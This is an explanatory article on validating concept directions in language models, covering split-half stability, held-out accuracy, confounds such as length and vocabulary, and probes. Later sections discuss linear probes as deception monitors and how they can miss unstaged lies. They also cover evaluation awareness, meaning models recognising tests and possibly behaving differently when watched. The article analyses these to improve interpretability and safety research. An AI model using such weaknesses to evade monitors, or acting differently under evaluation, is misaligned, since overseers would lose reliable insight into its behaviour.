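# Validating concept directions in neural networks: what stability, transfer, steering and ablation each show

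## What a concept direction is and what is claimed for it

A concept direction is a unit vector in the space of a neural network's internal states that, according to the researchers who extracted it, corresponds to a named concept such as truth, refusal or positive sentiment. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how, use these vectors to detect a concept in a language model's internal state and to strengthen or suppress it. Extraction takes little more than averaging and subtraction. It almost always returns some vector, so obtaining one does not show that it corresponds to the concept it is named after.

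### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the model keeps a running total for each token. The total starts as the embedding, and each layer in a stack adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it, even if no later layer depends on it.

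An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer and one token position. In the residual stream, this vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so no single number in the vector is special. Researchers therefore look for directions, which combine many of the numbers, rather than one number that represents a concept such as sentiment.

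### Extracting a direction

One example of a concept is sentiment, which Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied in detail in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. A researcher starts with contrast pairs, which are matched inputs meant to differ only in the concept, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher runs every sentence through the model and records the activation at a fixed layer and token position. Studies differ in the position they use. Tigges and colleagues took the activation at the adjective, while Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, take it at the last token, as a summary of the whole sentence.

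The next step is to average the activations of the positive sentences (μ₊) and of the negative sentences (μ₋) and subtract. The result is the mean difference, and dividing it by its own length gives the concept direction v:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

v = d / ‖d‖

Subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share on average, such as the topic of films or the grammar of the template. It keeps everything that differs between them, intended or not. For example, "terrible" is longer than "great" as well as more negative. Word length is then a confound, a property that varies with the concept in the data and that a researcher can mistake for it.

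To score a new text, one takes the dot product of its activation h with the direction:

s(h) = v·h

This projection score is the length of the activation's component along v. Researchers often use AUROC to summarise how well the score separates two groups. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

Another way to find a concept direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from activations. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and predicts "positive" when the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary between the two groups, and its weights form a vector perpendicular to that boundary. Scaled to unit length, this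 vector also serves as a concept direction, though it may differ from the one given by the mean difference.

Two further operations change the activation and let the model carry on computing from the changed version. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, with α setting the strength and its sign choosing between more and less of the concept. Ablation removes the component along the direction. In the form that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses for both, with v as the direction:

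steering: h → h + αv

ablation: h → h − (v·h)v

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the positive sentences average (4, 3) and the negative ones (1, −1). The mean difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). A new sentence with activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The positive average scores 4.8 and the negative average −0.2, so the new sentence is slightly nearer the negative side. Steering with α = 5 moves it to (5, 5), with a score of 7, well above the positive average. Ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6), with a score of 0. This score is not neutral, because the midpoint between the groups is 2.3 and an ablated sentence scores almost the same as an average negative one.

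### Four claims under one name

Someone who calls v "the sentiment direction" may be making any of four claims:

- Prediction: the score predicts the label in this dataset.
- Tracking: the score follows sentiment wherever sentiment occurs, in letters and sarcastic jokes as well as in film reviews, and stays put when only something else changes.
- Use: the model draws on this component of the activation in producing its output.
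- Steering: moving the activation along v changes the model's behaviour in the way the name suggests.

A score can predict a concept without tracking it, and Klein (2026) argues in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that even a perfect AUROC does not rule this out. Suppose the concept is a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, T, which is 1 if favourable and 0 if not, and let N be the opinion of the food, coded the same way. One score equals T. Another equals T + αN, where α is now a number between 0 and 1, say 0.5. Under the mixed score, reviews that praise the service get 1 or 1.5 and reviews that fault it get 0 or 0.5. The first group still ranks above the second, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. Yet reversing only the opinion of the food changes the mixed score by 0.5, half as much as reversing the opinion of the service. If opinions come in degrees, the mixed score can also misrank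 reviews, placing a mild complaint about the service in a review that raves about the food above a mild compliment in one that harshly criticises the food.

A direction can also track a concept accurately but score lower on a test because the labels don't match the concept. Suppose the labels for sentiment come from star ratings, and some customers give one star to a blender they love because the courier was late. A direction that tracks the sentiment of the text perfectly won't match those labels, and a direction that also tracks complaints about couriers may score higher.

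A direction can track a concept without the model using it. When a user asks a model to count the words in a review, the residual stream may accurately record the review's sentiment, but the count does not depend on it. Even when the user asks whether the review is favourable, the later layers may compute the answer from another component of the activation that carries the same information. A model may also use a direction that has the wrong name. For example, a component that registers emphatic wording could be mislabelled as favourable sentiment because emphasis happens to go with praise in a set of film reviews. The model may well use this component when choosing the tone of a reply, and removing it would change the output, but a furious letter would also score high on it.

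Steering also doesn't reliably show whether a model uses a direction. A large enough push can take an activation to a region that no ordinary text reaches, and the output may then change for reasons that have little to do with how the model handles ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues raise this worry about their own steering test, although the smoothness of the change and their other interventions gave them some confidence in the result. The vector may also directly raise the probability of the word "wonderful", even though real reviews barely differ along it. Steering can also fail to change the output when the model does use the direction. For example, if a model represents sentiment in two components and draws on both, it may give the same answer when an experimenter shifts only one of them.

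Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational claims concern which things occur together, interventional claims concern what happens on average when someone changes something, and counterfactual claims concern what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence for a claim at one level is not enough to support a claim at a higher level. In their example, a representation that predicts whether a model will refuse a request shows that refusal can be decoded at that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations produces more refusals, this shows that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but it does not identify the mechanism. Claims about prediction are associational, and claims about steering are interventional. Claims about use can be counterfactual,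 such as the claim that the sentiment component is why the model gave this answer to this prompt. The ladder alone does not settle claims about tracking, which concern whether a relation found on one set of inputs holds on others.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier when testing for traits that nobody can observe directly. They distinguish a test's reliability, which is how consistent its results are when it is repeated, from its validity, which is how well it measures the trait it is named for.

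Suppose a researcher records the shoe size of every pupil in a primary school and calls it a vocabulary score. Two measurements a day apart agree almost perfectly, and the score predicts vocabulary across the school because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Repeating the measurement would never reveal that the score measures foot size, but comparing children of the same age probably would.

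*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of how to validate a test when there is no fully adequate criterion for the quality it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. If someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Ambition becomes hard to defend if scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and, just as importantly, have almost no relation to social class or vocational aims.

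Cronbach and Meehl say that whether stable scores count for or against an interpretation depends on the theory of the trait, and they warn that "high internal consistency may lower validity". They also don't want a test to match its criterion too closely. Churchgoers should score higher than others on a scale of attitudes toward the church, but some people attend without enthusiasm, so a scale that sorted the two groups perfectly would be measuring attendance. Similarly, a sentiment direction that reproduces star ratings without error may be measuring the ratings rather than sentiment.

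Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. They add that a test can fail by correlating too strongly with tests of things it should differ from. By these definitions, split stability, the cosine similarity between directions extracted from separate halves of the data (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones), is close to pure reliability. Both halves come from the same prompts and procedure, so a confound in one is also in the other, and the two directions can agree closely while both are wrong.

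The parallel with psychology is limited because interpretability researchers have more experimental control. They can edit a network's activations directly and rerun the same input as often as needed, whereas a psychologist can seldom change a person's anxiety while holding everything else fixed.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The use of concept directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so that the projection onto that direction increases with the presence of the concept. If the hypothesis is true of a given concept, researchers can use the same vector to detect the concept, add it and remove it.

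*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples. For instance, language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which features are linear, so it also lends little support to any particular direction. Evidence that sentiment is linear in one model does not show that deception is, or that sentiment is linear in another model. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

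Theory also only partly connects prediction with steering. Lee and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues that distinguishes a measurement version of the hypothesis (a linear probe can measure the concept) from an intervention version (adding a vector can change it). The work unifies the two under a suitable choice of geometry, but only for the last layer of the network, whereas researchers often take their directions from middle layers.

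### Why the difference matters in use

Researchers have begun to use concept directions in safety work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probing began as a way to diagnose what information a frozen model contains and became a tool for active monitoring. Probes are attractive partly because they need little extra compute. They reuse activations the model has already computed, whereas a text-based monitor needs another model to process the output. Deception is a natural target for probes because a deceptive model may produce text that looks innocent. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) conclude that such probes are promising for future monitoring systems but do not yet perform well enough to be a robust defence.

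A deception monitor needs a score that tracks deception, including in lies that developers did not stage or label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) warns that probes learn spurious correlations in their training data, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently. A direction found from one kind of lie could therefore miss another kind entirely, with no drop in its score on the original test. The monitor does not strictly need the use claim, because a score that rose with every deception would be useful even if the model never used that component.

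Claims about what a model represents or believes need more evidence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) want techniques that determine whether a model believes a given statement, and they take seriously the possibility that earlier probes found features that only correlate with truth. If a direction separated true statements from false ones on every topic but had no effect on what the model wrote, it would be hard to justify calling it the model's belief.

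## Stability across samples and accuracy on held-out data

The simplest check on a concept direction is to extract it again from different examples. If the second direction points a different way, the first depended heavily on the particular examples used. A related check is to test whether the direction correctly classifies examples that weren't used to extract it. Both checks take little effort, but a direction that tracks the wrong property can pass both.

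### How split-half tests work

Split stability, which many papers call split-half agreement, compares the directions from two random halves of the contrast pairs. A single split can give unusually high or low agreement by chance, so it is better to average over many. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) average over 100 splits in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*.

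Pairs that share something besides the concept must stay in the same half. Suppose a dataset has ten topics with four pairs each, and each topic's vocabulary shifts its four pairs in the same way. If each half gets two pairs from every topic, the halves agree partly because they contain the same shifts. For example, say the concept adds a vector of squared length 1 to every pair difference, each topic adds a random vector of squared length 20 to the differences of its four pairs, and each pair adds another random vector of squared length 20 to its own difference. The expected agreement is then about 0.75 if every topic is in both halves, and about 0.17 if each half has five whole topics. The lower figure is the relevant one for using the direction on new topics. Said and colleagues, whose dataset has four pairs on each of 25 topics, always keep each topic's four pairs together.

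Each half contains only half the data, so the agreement understates the reliability of a direction extracted from the full dataset. The Spearman–Brown correction, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, adjusts for this. If r is the agreement between halves, then

2r / (1 + r)

estimates the agreement between two directions that each come from a sample as large as the full one. An agreement of 0.6 becomes 0.75. The correction assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent, and Said and colleagues caution that the assumptions behind it may not hold for activations. They also used it to estimate how similar the directions from two versions of a text should be if the versions differed only by independent sampling error. When they compared Hausa and Yoruba messages with the same messages machine-translated into English and back, the directions were more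 similar than this in all fifteen comparisons. The translations come from the original messages, so the two versions share many of the same quirks.

Some researchers instead use a bootstrap, drawing new samples of the original size with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) had 32 training pairs for each of six moral categories, such as care and loyalty. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on each of 200 resamples, compared its direction with the one from all 32 pairs, and called the direction stable if the average cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. In the small language model OLMo-2 1B, most directions missed this threshold in the first six layers, with averages of 0.74 to 0.80, and nearly all exceeded it in the last ten.

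A bootstrap cosine can't be compared directly with a split-half cosine, because the resampled and full-data directions come from the same pairs and so share sampling errors. For a mean difference, the expected bootstrap cosine is about 0.71 even if the pairs share no signal, and a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a split-half cosine of about 0.28. The figures will differ for trained probes like Reblitz-Richardson's, but the overlap inflates their cosines too.

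### What stability rules out

Activations have thousands of dimensions, and researchers often extract directions from only a few dozen or a few hundred pairs, so any direction they find could easily be a product of sampling noise. They can test for this by extracting a direction from each half of the data and comparing the two. Close agreement means the result is not due to which sentences happened to be in the sample, while unrelated directions mean there is no single direction to interpret.

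Stability across samples matters most when nobody has specified a concept in advance. *TOPol* (Gomez, Taibi and Kooistra, 2025) searches for contrasts within a topic by splitting its documents into two clusters, taking the direction between them, removing that direction from the activations and splitting again. The clustering algorithm returns two clusters even if the documents form no natural groups, so *TOPol* reruns the whole search on two separate halves of each topic's documents and keeps a direction only if both halves produce it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. On 9,986 Amazon reviews in 14 topics, 543 of 719 candidates passed.

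Gomez and colleagues defend the threshold by noting that two random directions in the model's 2,560-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But activations do not spread evenly through the space. If they form an elongated cloud, a two-way split will tend to cut across its long axis in both halves of the data, whether or not the cloud contains two groups. Gomez and colleagues leave to future work the test of running the filter on random or label-shuffled directions, which would give a better idea of how selective it is.

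In each topic, between 33 and 45 directions passed the stability filter, and one of them resembled the difference between low-rated and high-rated reviews, with cosines from 0.71 to 0.97. The search had no access to the ratings, so this is good evidence that it can find sentiment. However, another 106 directions that passed the filter were just as reproducible and had cosines below 0.3 with the rating direction. One direction from the search separated reviews of computer peripherals from reviews of audio equipment. Passing the filter therefore does not show which direction is sentiment.

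Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, uses split-half agreement to measure noise rather than as a filter. Henry follows the directions for 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models. Between the start and end of the layers in which a concept takes shape, its direction changes a great deal, with an average cosine of only 0.285. Directions computed from separate halves of the data at a single layer had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models, so noise probably explains little of the change. Henry acknowledges that this comparison probably understates the noise somewhat, because it uses the layer where the signal is strongest, and estimates from earlier layers are likely to be noisier.

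Henry's dataset also shows that a stable direction can have the wrong name. The negative examples were supposed to lack the concept, but human raters found that many of the negatives for deception, causation and moral valence expressed its opposite. The negatives for moral valence, for instance, were morally bad rather than neutral. The resulting directions are stable, but according to Henry they follow the contrast between opposites rather than the presence of the concept. Automated tests could not have found the problem, because a probe can separate opposites too. In a simpler mistake, about 72% of the pairs for exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system) originally had their positive and negative labels swapped. Directions computed from two halves of such a dataset would tend to match each other while pointing away from the concept.

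### Why a confound survives

A simple model shows why more data does not help with errors like these. Let the difference between the two activations in contrast pair i be

δᵢ = a·c + b·s + εᵢ

Here c is a unit vector for the concept, and s is a unit vector perpendicular to c for a surface property such as length. The members of a pair differ by a in the concept and by b in the surface property. The last term is noise, independent across pairs, with mean zero and mean squared length σ².

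Averaging over m pairs leaves a·c + b·s as it was and reduces the expected squared length of the noise to σ²/m. The squared length of the mean difference from one half is therefore about a² + b² + σ²/m. The dot product of the mean differences from the two halves is only about a² + b², because independent noise vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the expected agreement:

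r ≈ (a² + b²) / (a² + b² + σ²/m)

The formula treats the concept and the surface property alike. Anything that differs consistently within pairs in both halves counts as signal, and so does any effect of the prompt wording that the halves share. How close the direction comes to the concept is a separate matter. Its cosine with c is about

a / √(a² + b² + σ²/m)

and no amount of data can raise this above a / √(a² + b²). The table gives values for a = 1 and σ = 10.

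| Pairs per half (m) | Surface difference (b) | Agreement between halves | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

With the confound present, using ten times as much data raises the agreement to 0.98, but the cosine with the concept stays below 0.32. Removing the confound at m = 50 lowers the agreement from 0.83 to 0.33 and doubles the cosine with the concept. Two directions in the table have an agreement of 0.83, although one is nearly right and the other mostly follows length. Researchers who choose the layer or dataset with the most stable direction may therefore be selecting for confounds.

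### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

This nearly happened to Said and colleagues, who measured the stability of sentiment directions in three languages. Each of their contrast pairs consists of a pleased message and an annoyed message about the same topic, written by native speakers. They tested three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and AfroLlama, a model from Jacaranda Health. For each model and language, they used ten topics to find the layer with the highest agreement and the other fifteen to measure agreement at that layer. They also trained a linear probe on the first ten topics and tested it on the fifteen. With activations from the final token, the four models gave these ranges:

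| Language | Agreement between halves | Probe accuracy at the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.737–0.870 | 0.967–1.000 |
| Hausa | 0.589–0.762 | 0.767–0.867 |
| Yoruba | 0.101–0.399 | 0.625–0.742 |

Said and colleagues repeated the analysis with twenty different divisions of the topics. English came first and Yoruba last in all 77 cases that gave a result for every language. Three languages are too few to show why. The models' tokenizers break Yoruba words into more pieces, but Yoruba also differs from English in grammar and probably in the amount of training data.

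The probes beat chance even where the directions barely agreed. The lowest agreement, 0.101, came from the smallest Gemma model in Yoruba, and its confidence interval includes zero. A probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of new messages correctly, with an interval of 54% to 72%. This could happen because, in the simple model above, a direction from one half has a cosine of about √r with the direction that unlimited data would give. An agreement of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.32, which is enough to do better than chance. Another possibility, which Said and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that different topics contain different clues to sentiment, each good enough for prediction.

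Henry describes a similar gap in gemma-2-2b. Probes trained on half of the pairs ranked the other half with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.999, yet the mean differences from the two halves had cosine similarities of only 0.62 to 0.90. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, these similarities were at least 0.96.

Said and colleagues found the opposite failure, a stable direction with the wrong meaning, when they checked for length. To get a length direction, they averaged the two activations in each pair, then subtracted the mean for pairs with fewer words than the median from the mean for pairs with more. They excluded any layer where the sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.15 or more with the length direction. Without this rule, their procedure would have chosen layer 2 for AfroLlama in Yoruba when they averaged activations over all tokens. The agreement there was 0.943, higher than in any of their English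 results, but the sentiment direction's cosine with the length direction was 0.997.

The most reproducible "sentiment" direction in that setting was almost exactly a length direction. Averaging over tokens may be part of the reason. Said and colleagues included special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. Gomez and colleagues leave these tokens out of their averages because they have disproportionately large activations. One such token makes up more of the average in a short message than in a long one. If annoyed and pleased messages tend to differ in length, this alone could produce a stable difference between their averages.

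No layer met the 0.15 limit in this case. Raising the limit to 0.20 admits layer 32, where agreement on the evaluation topics is only 0.385. Changing the limit between 0.10 and 0.25 affected which layer was chosen, or whether any layer qualified, in eight of the 24 combinations of model, language and averaging method, so Said and colleagues recommend that researchers report the limit. This kind of check detects only the confounds that researchers thought to measure.

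### Stability and nearest neighbours for 1,036 concepts

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) ran split-half tests on a much larger scale. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as warmth and coldness. Matched stories share a premise and characters but express opposite sides. The researchers extracted mean differences from models in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

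With only 8 stories per side, two independently extracted directions had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model, but they still ranked new stories well, with median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93. With 128 stories per side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 and the AUROC to at least 0.985. This rise closely fits the formula for expected agreement, under which a cosine of 0.43 at 8 stories implies 0.92 at 128. Directions extracted from two halves of the full dataset, with 500 stories per side in each half, had a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995.

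Scherbakov and colleagues then compared each concept with its nearest neighbour, a harder test than comparing it with chance. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the direction for empathy versus indifference. A split-half agreement of 0.94 would therefore not be enough to tell warmth from empathy, even though it is far above the chance level near zero. They used the sine of the angle between directions as a distance, corrected the agreement for the size of the full dataset, and divided each concept's distance from its nearest neighbour by the estimated noise. The ratio exceeded 2.4 for every concept in all three models, so the difference between the warmth and empathy directions is not sampling noise.

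The comparison covers only the other directions on the list, all of which come from stories by the same two language models. It does not include a direction for vocabulary, which is an obvious possible confound. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. Scherbakov and colleagues built a classifier from word counts alone, and it separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986.

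Directions also took more stories to settle when the two sides of a concept pair used similar words. The slowest 5% of pairs in all three models included truthfulness versus lying, egoism versus altruism, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization (pursuing a goal other than the intended one). These distinctions depend more on what a story means than on the words it uses. The formula predicts this pattern if differences in wording contribute to the signal, although some of those differences are part of the concept, as when someone admits an error by apologising.

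To test how much the directions depend on particular words, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place" for ten concepts. In the layer they report in detail, eight of the ten new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The exceptions were universalism at 0.91 and "utilitarian push" at 0.78. Replacing 60 other words left all ten at 0.98 or above. This makes it unlikely that most of the directions depend on a few telltale words. It is weaker evidence that they don't depend on vocabulary in general, since hundreds of less distinctive words remained.

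### What held-out accuracy adds

Held-out accuracy helps detect overfitting. When activations have far more dimensions than there are training examples, a probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Only success on new examples shows that the probe found a pattern that extends beyond the training set. But the held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so a confound in the training set is in the test set too.

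In the model of pair differences, with a = 1, b = 3 and σ = 10 as before, noise spread evenly over 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1 along any one direction. A direction that follows only the concept then gives the higher score to the correct member of a new pair 84% of the time. The direction that mixes the concept with length does so 99.9% of the time, as does a direction that follows length alone. A researcher who chose among the three by held-out accuracy would therefore reject the one that follows only the concept.

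Holding out a whole category of examples makes the test harder. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted directions from stories written by one language model and tested them on stories written by another. The median AUROC was between 0.993 and 0.998, even though directions from the two sets of stories had a median cosine similarity of only about 0.87. This rules out quirks of one model's writing as the explanation for the high accuracy. But both models wrote from the same instructions, and Scherbakov and colleagues say these tests show generalisation only within their synthetic stories.

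John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to check whether a probe is memorising its training data. They gave each word a random label, the same at every occurrence, and trained a probe to predict the labels. Because the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe can only learn them by memorising which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. If the gap is small, the accuracy on the real task may come from the probe's capacity to memorise and be little evidence about the model's representations.

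Control tasks are useful against memorisation but do not detect confounds. Random labels are unrelated to length and vocabulary as well as to the concept, so a length detector passes easily. A classifier that Scherbakov and colleagues built using only word counts would also pass. Its median AUROC was 0.986 with the real labels and fell to between 0.48 and 0.50 in the pairs where they shuffled the labels.

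### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be when it relies only on confounds. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For each object, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They ran this probe on more images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as positive. Then they trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary negatives, so the second probe for horses was trained without any images of horses.

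On test sets where half the images contained the object, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, such as the one between horses and pasture.

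The design probably exaggerates the overlap. The researchers selected false positives that scored high on the first direction, so a probe trained to detect them would resemble the first to some extent anyway. Some false positives may also contain features that belong to the concept itself, such as a lorry's wheels when the concept is a car, rather than features that only accompany it, such as a road. Still, visualisations by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also suggest that the car probes respond to roads and vegetation, and that some building probes respond to the upper corners of an image, perhaps as a sign of open sky.

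They propose three kinds of measure to report alongside accuracy. Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images with the background replaced by a random image that does not contain the object. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the object that lies inside its outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the projection score changes after flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. The table compares three ways of finding a direction on the first two measures.

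| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Mean difference | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Probe trained to match object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |

The method with by far the lowest ordinary accuracy scores highest on both other measures. Extra training data helped the linear probes but did not make the mean differences more accurate. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If 99 of 100 positive images contain a spurious feature, the one exception hardly changes the mean, but a classifier can give it more weight.

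Part of the drop from 0.83 to 0.55 may occur because an object pasted onto a random background is unlike the photographs the network was trained on. Augmentation robustness is above 0.9 for every method and every change to the image, but a random direction in such a high-dimensional space would also score close to 1, because almost any change in the activation is nearly perpendicular to that direction.

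Hard accuracy is the easiest of the three to adapt to language. If the annoyed messages in a training set are longer than the pleased ones, a researcher can write a test set in which the annoyed messages are shorter. In the worked example, the direction that mixed sentiment with length ordered 99.9% of new pairs correctly. If only the length difference were reversed, it would order 99.4% of them wrongly.

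## Changing the prompts that define the concept: directions for being evaluated

Split-half tests and held-out examples keep the wording that defines the concept fixed, so they cannot show how much a direction depends on that wording. Testing this requires expressing the same concept in other words and extracting the direction again. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. The resulting directions were very different.

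Evaluation awareness matters because a safety test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They therefore looked for evaluation awareness in the model's activations.

### Two recipes for the direction

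Nguyen and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one of their contrast pairs, a user asks whether the model is aware of being evaluated and offers the choices "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". One member of the pair ends with the answer A and the other with B. To get the direction, the researchers recorded the activation at the answer and took the mean difference over all pairs. They made A and B equally common on each side. To score a new prompt, they projected the activation at every token onto the direction and averaged the results.

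Nguyen and colleagues tested the direction on a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset with 200 items labelled as evaluation and 200 labelled as deployment, meaning ordinary use. The direction's AUROC was 0.816 at the best layer, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for a count of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. From this they concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and was not simply exploiting spurious correlations.

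Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) used a second recipe in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They wrote 16 contrast pairs, which Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) later reused in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one includes "You are talking to a real user" and the other includes "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

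The first recipe contrasts answers in which the model affirms or denies that it is in a test, while the second contrasts prompts that give different accounts of who the model is talking to. Either resulting direction could be called "the evaluation-awareness direction", and the method of mean differences provides no basis for choosing between them.

### Opposite trends with model size

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the first recipe to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured how far each layer's AUROC was from 0.5 and gave each model the score of its best layer. AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.3 both score 0.2, even though at 0.3 the direction tends to rank real requests above tests. Larger models scored higher, and Chaudhary and colleagues proposed using the trend to forecast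 evaluation awareness in future models. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the main analysis because those models did not follow the trend, and cited reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reports no such trend across 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at 14 billion. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The best layer also changed with size. In Qwen 2.5, it was near the end of the network at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and within the first few layers at 14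 and 32 billion.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël wrote twelve framings, which are short paragraphs of instructions that come with a task. Six evaluation framings present the task as part of an evaluation, and six deployment framings present it as ordinary use. In one evaluation framing, human supervisors are watching a monitored trial. In one deployment framing, the model is in a private chat with an ordinary person, and in another it is halfway through a job as a user's agent. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 pairs, and each pair yields a direction. The task text is identical on both sides of every pair, so the mean difference can come only from the framings.

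Noël extracted these directions from ten models. Two directions from the same framing pair but different halves of the tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two directions from different framing pairs averaged 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. The gap remained when Noël took activations from the last token only, with averages of 0.9835 and 0.3520.

The split stability is nearly perfect because every contrast pair has the same two framings and the task text largely cancels, leaving little noise. A single task recovered a framing pair's direction with a cosine of 0.9925. Each yes-or-no pair contains a different question, and the direction from a single pair had a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set, although the split stability for these pairs was still 0.931.

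Noël attributes 27.3% of the variation in the directions to a component that all 36 share, 39.9% to the choice of evaluation framing and 31.5% to the choice of deployment framing. Given these shares, two directions with no framing in common would have an average cosine of about 0.27. The overall average is higher, at 0.3749, because some of the directions compared have one framing in common. A direction from one framing pair would have a cosine of about 0.52 with the shared component, and the average of all 36 directions would have a cosine of about 0.83 with it. The shared component is the best candidate in this design for a general direction of evaluation awareness, but it could still contain a confound, for instance if all six evaluation framings are more official in tone than the deployment framings.

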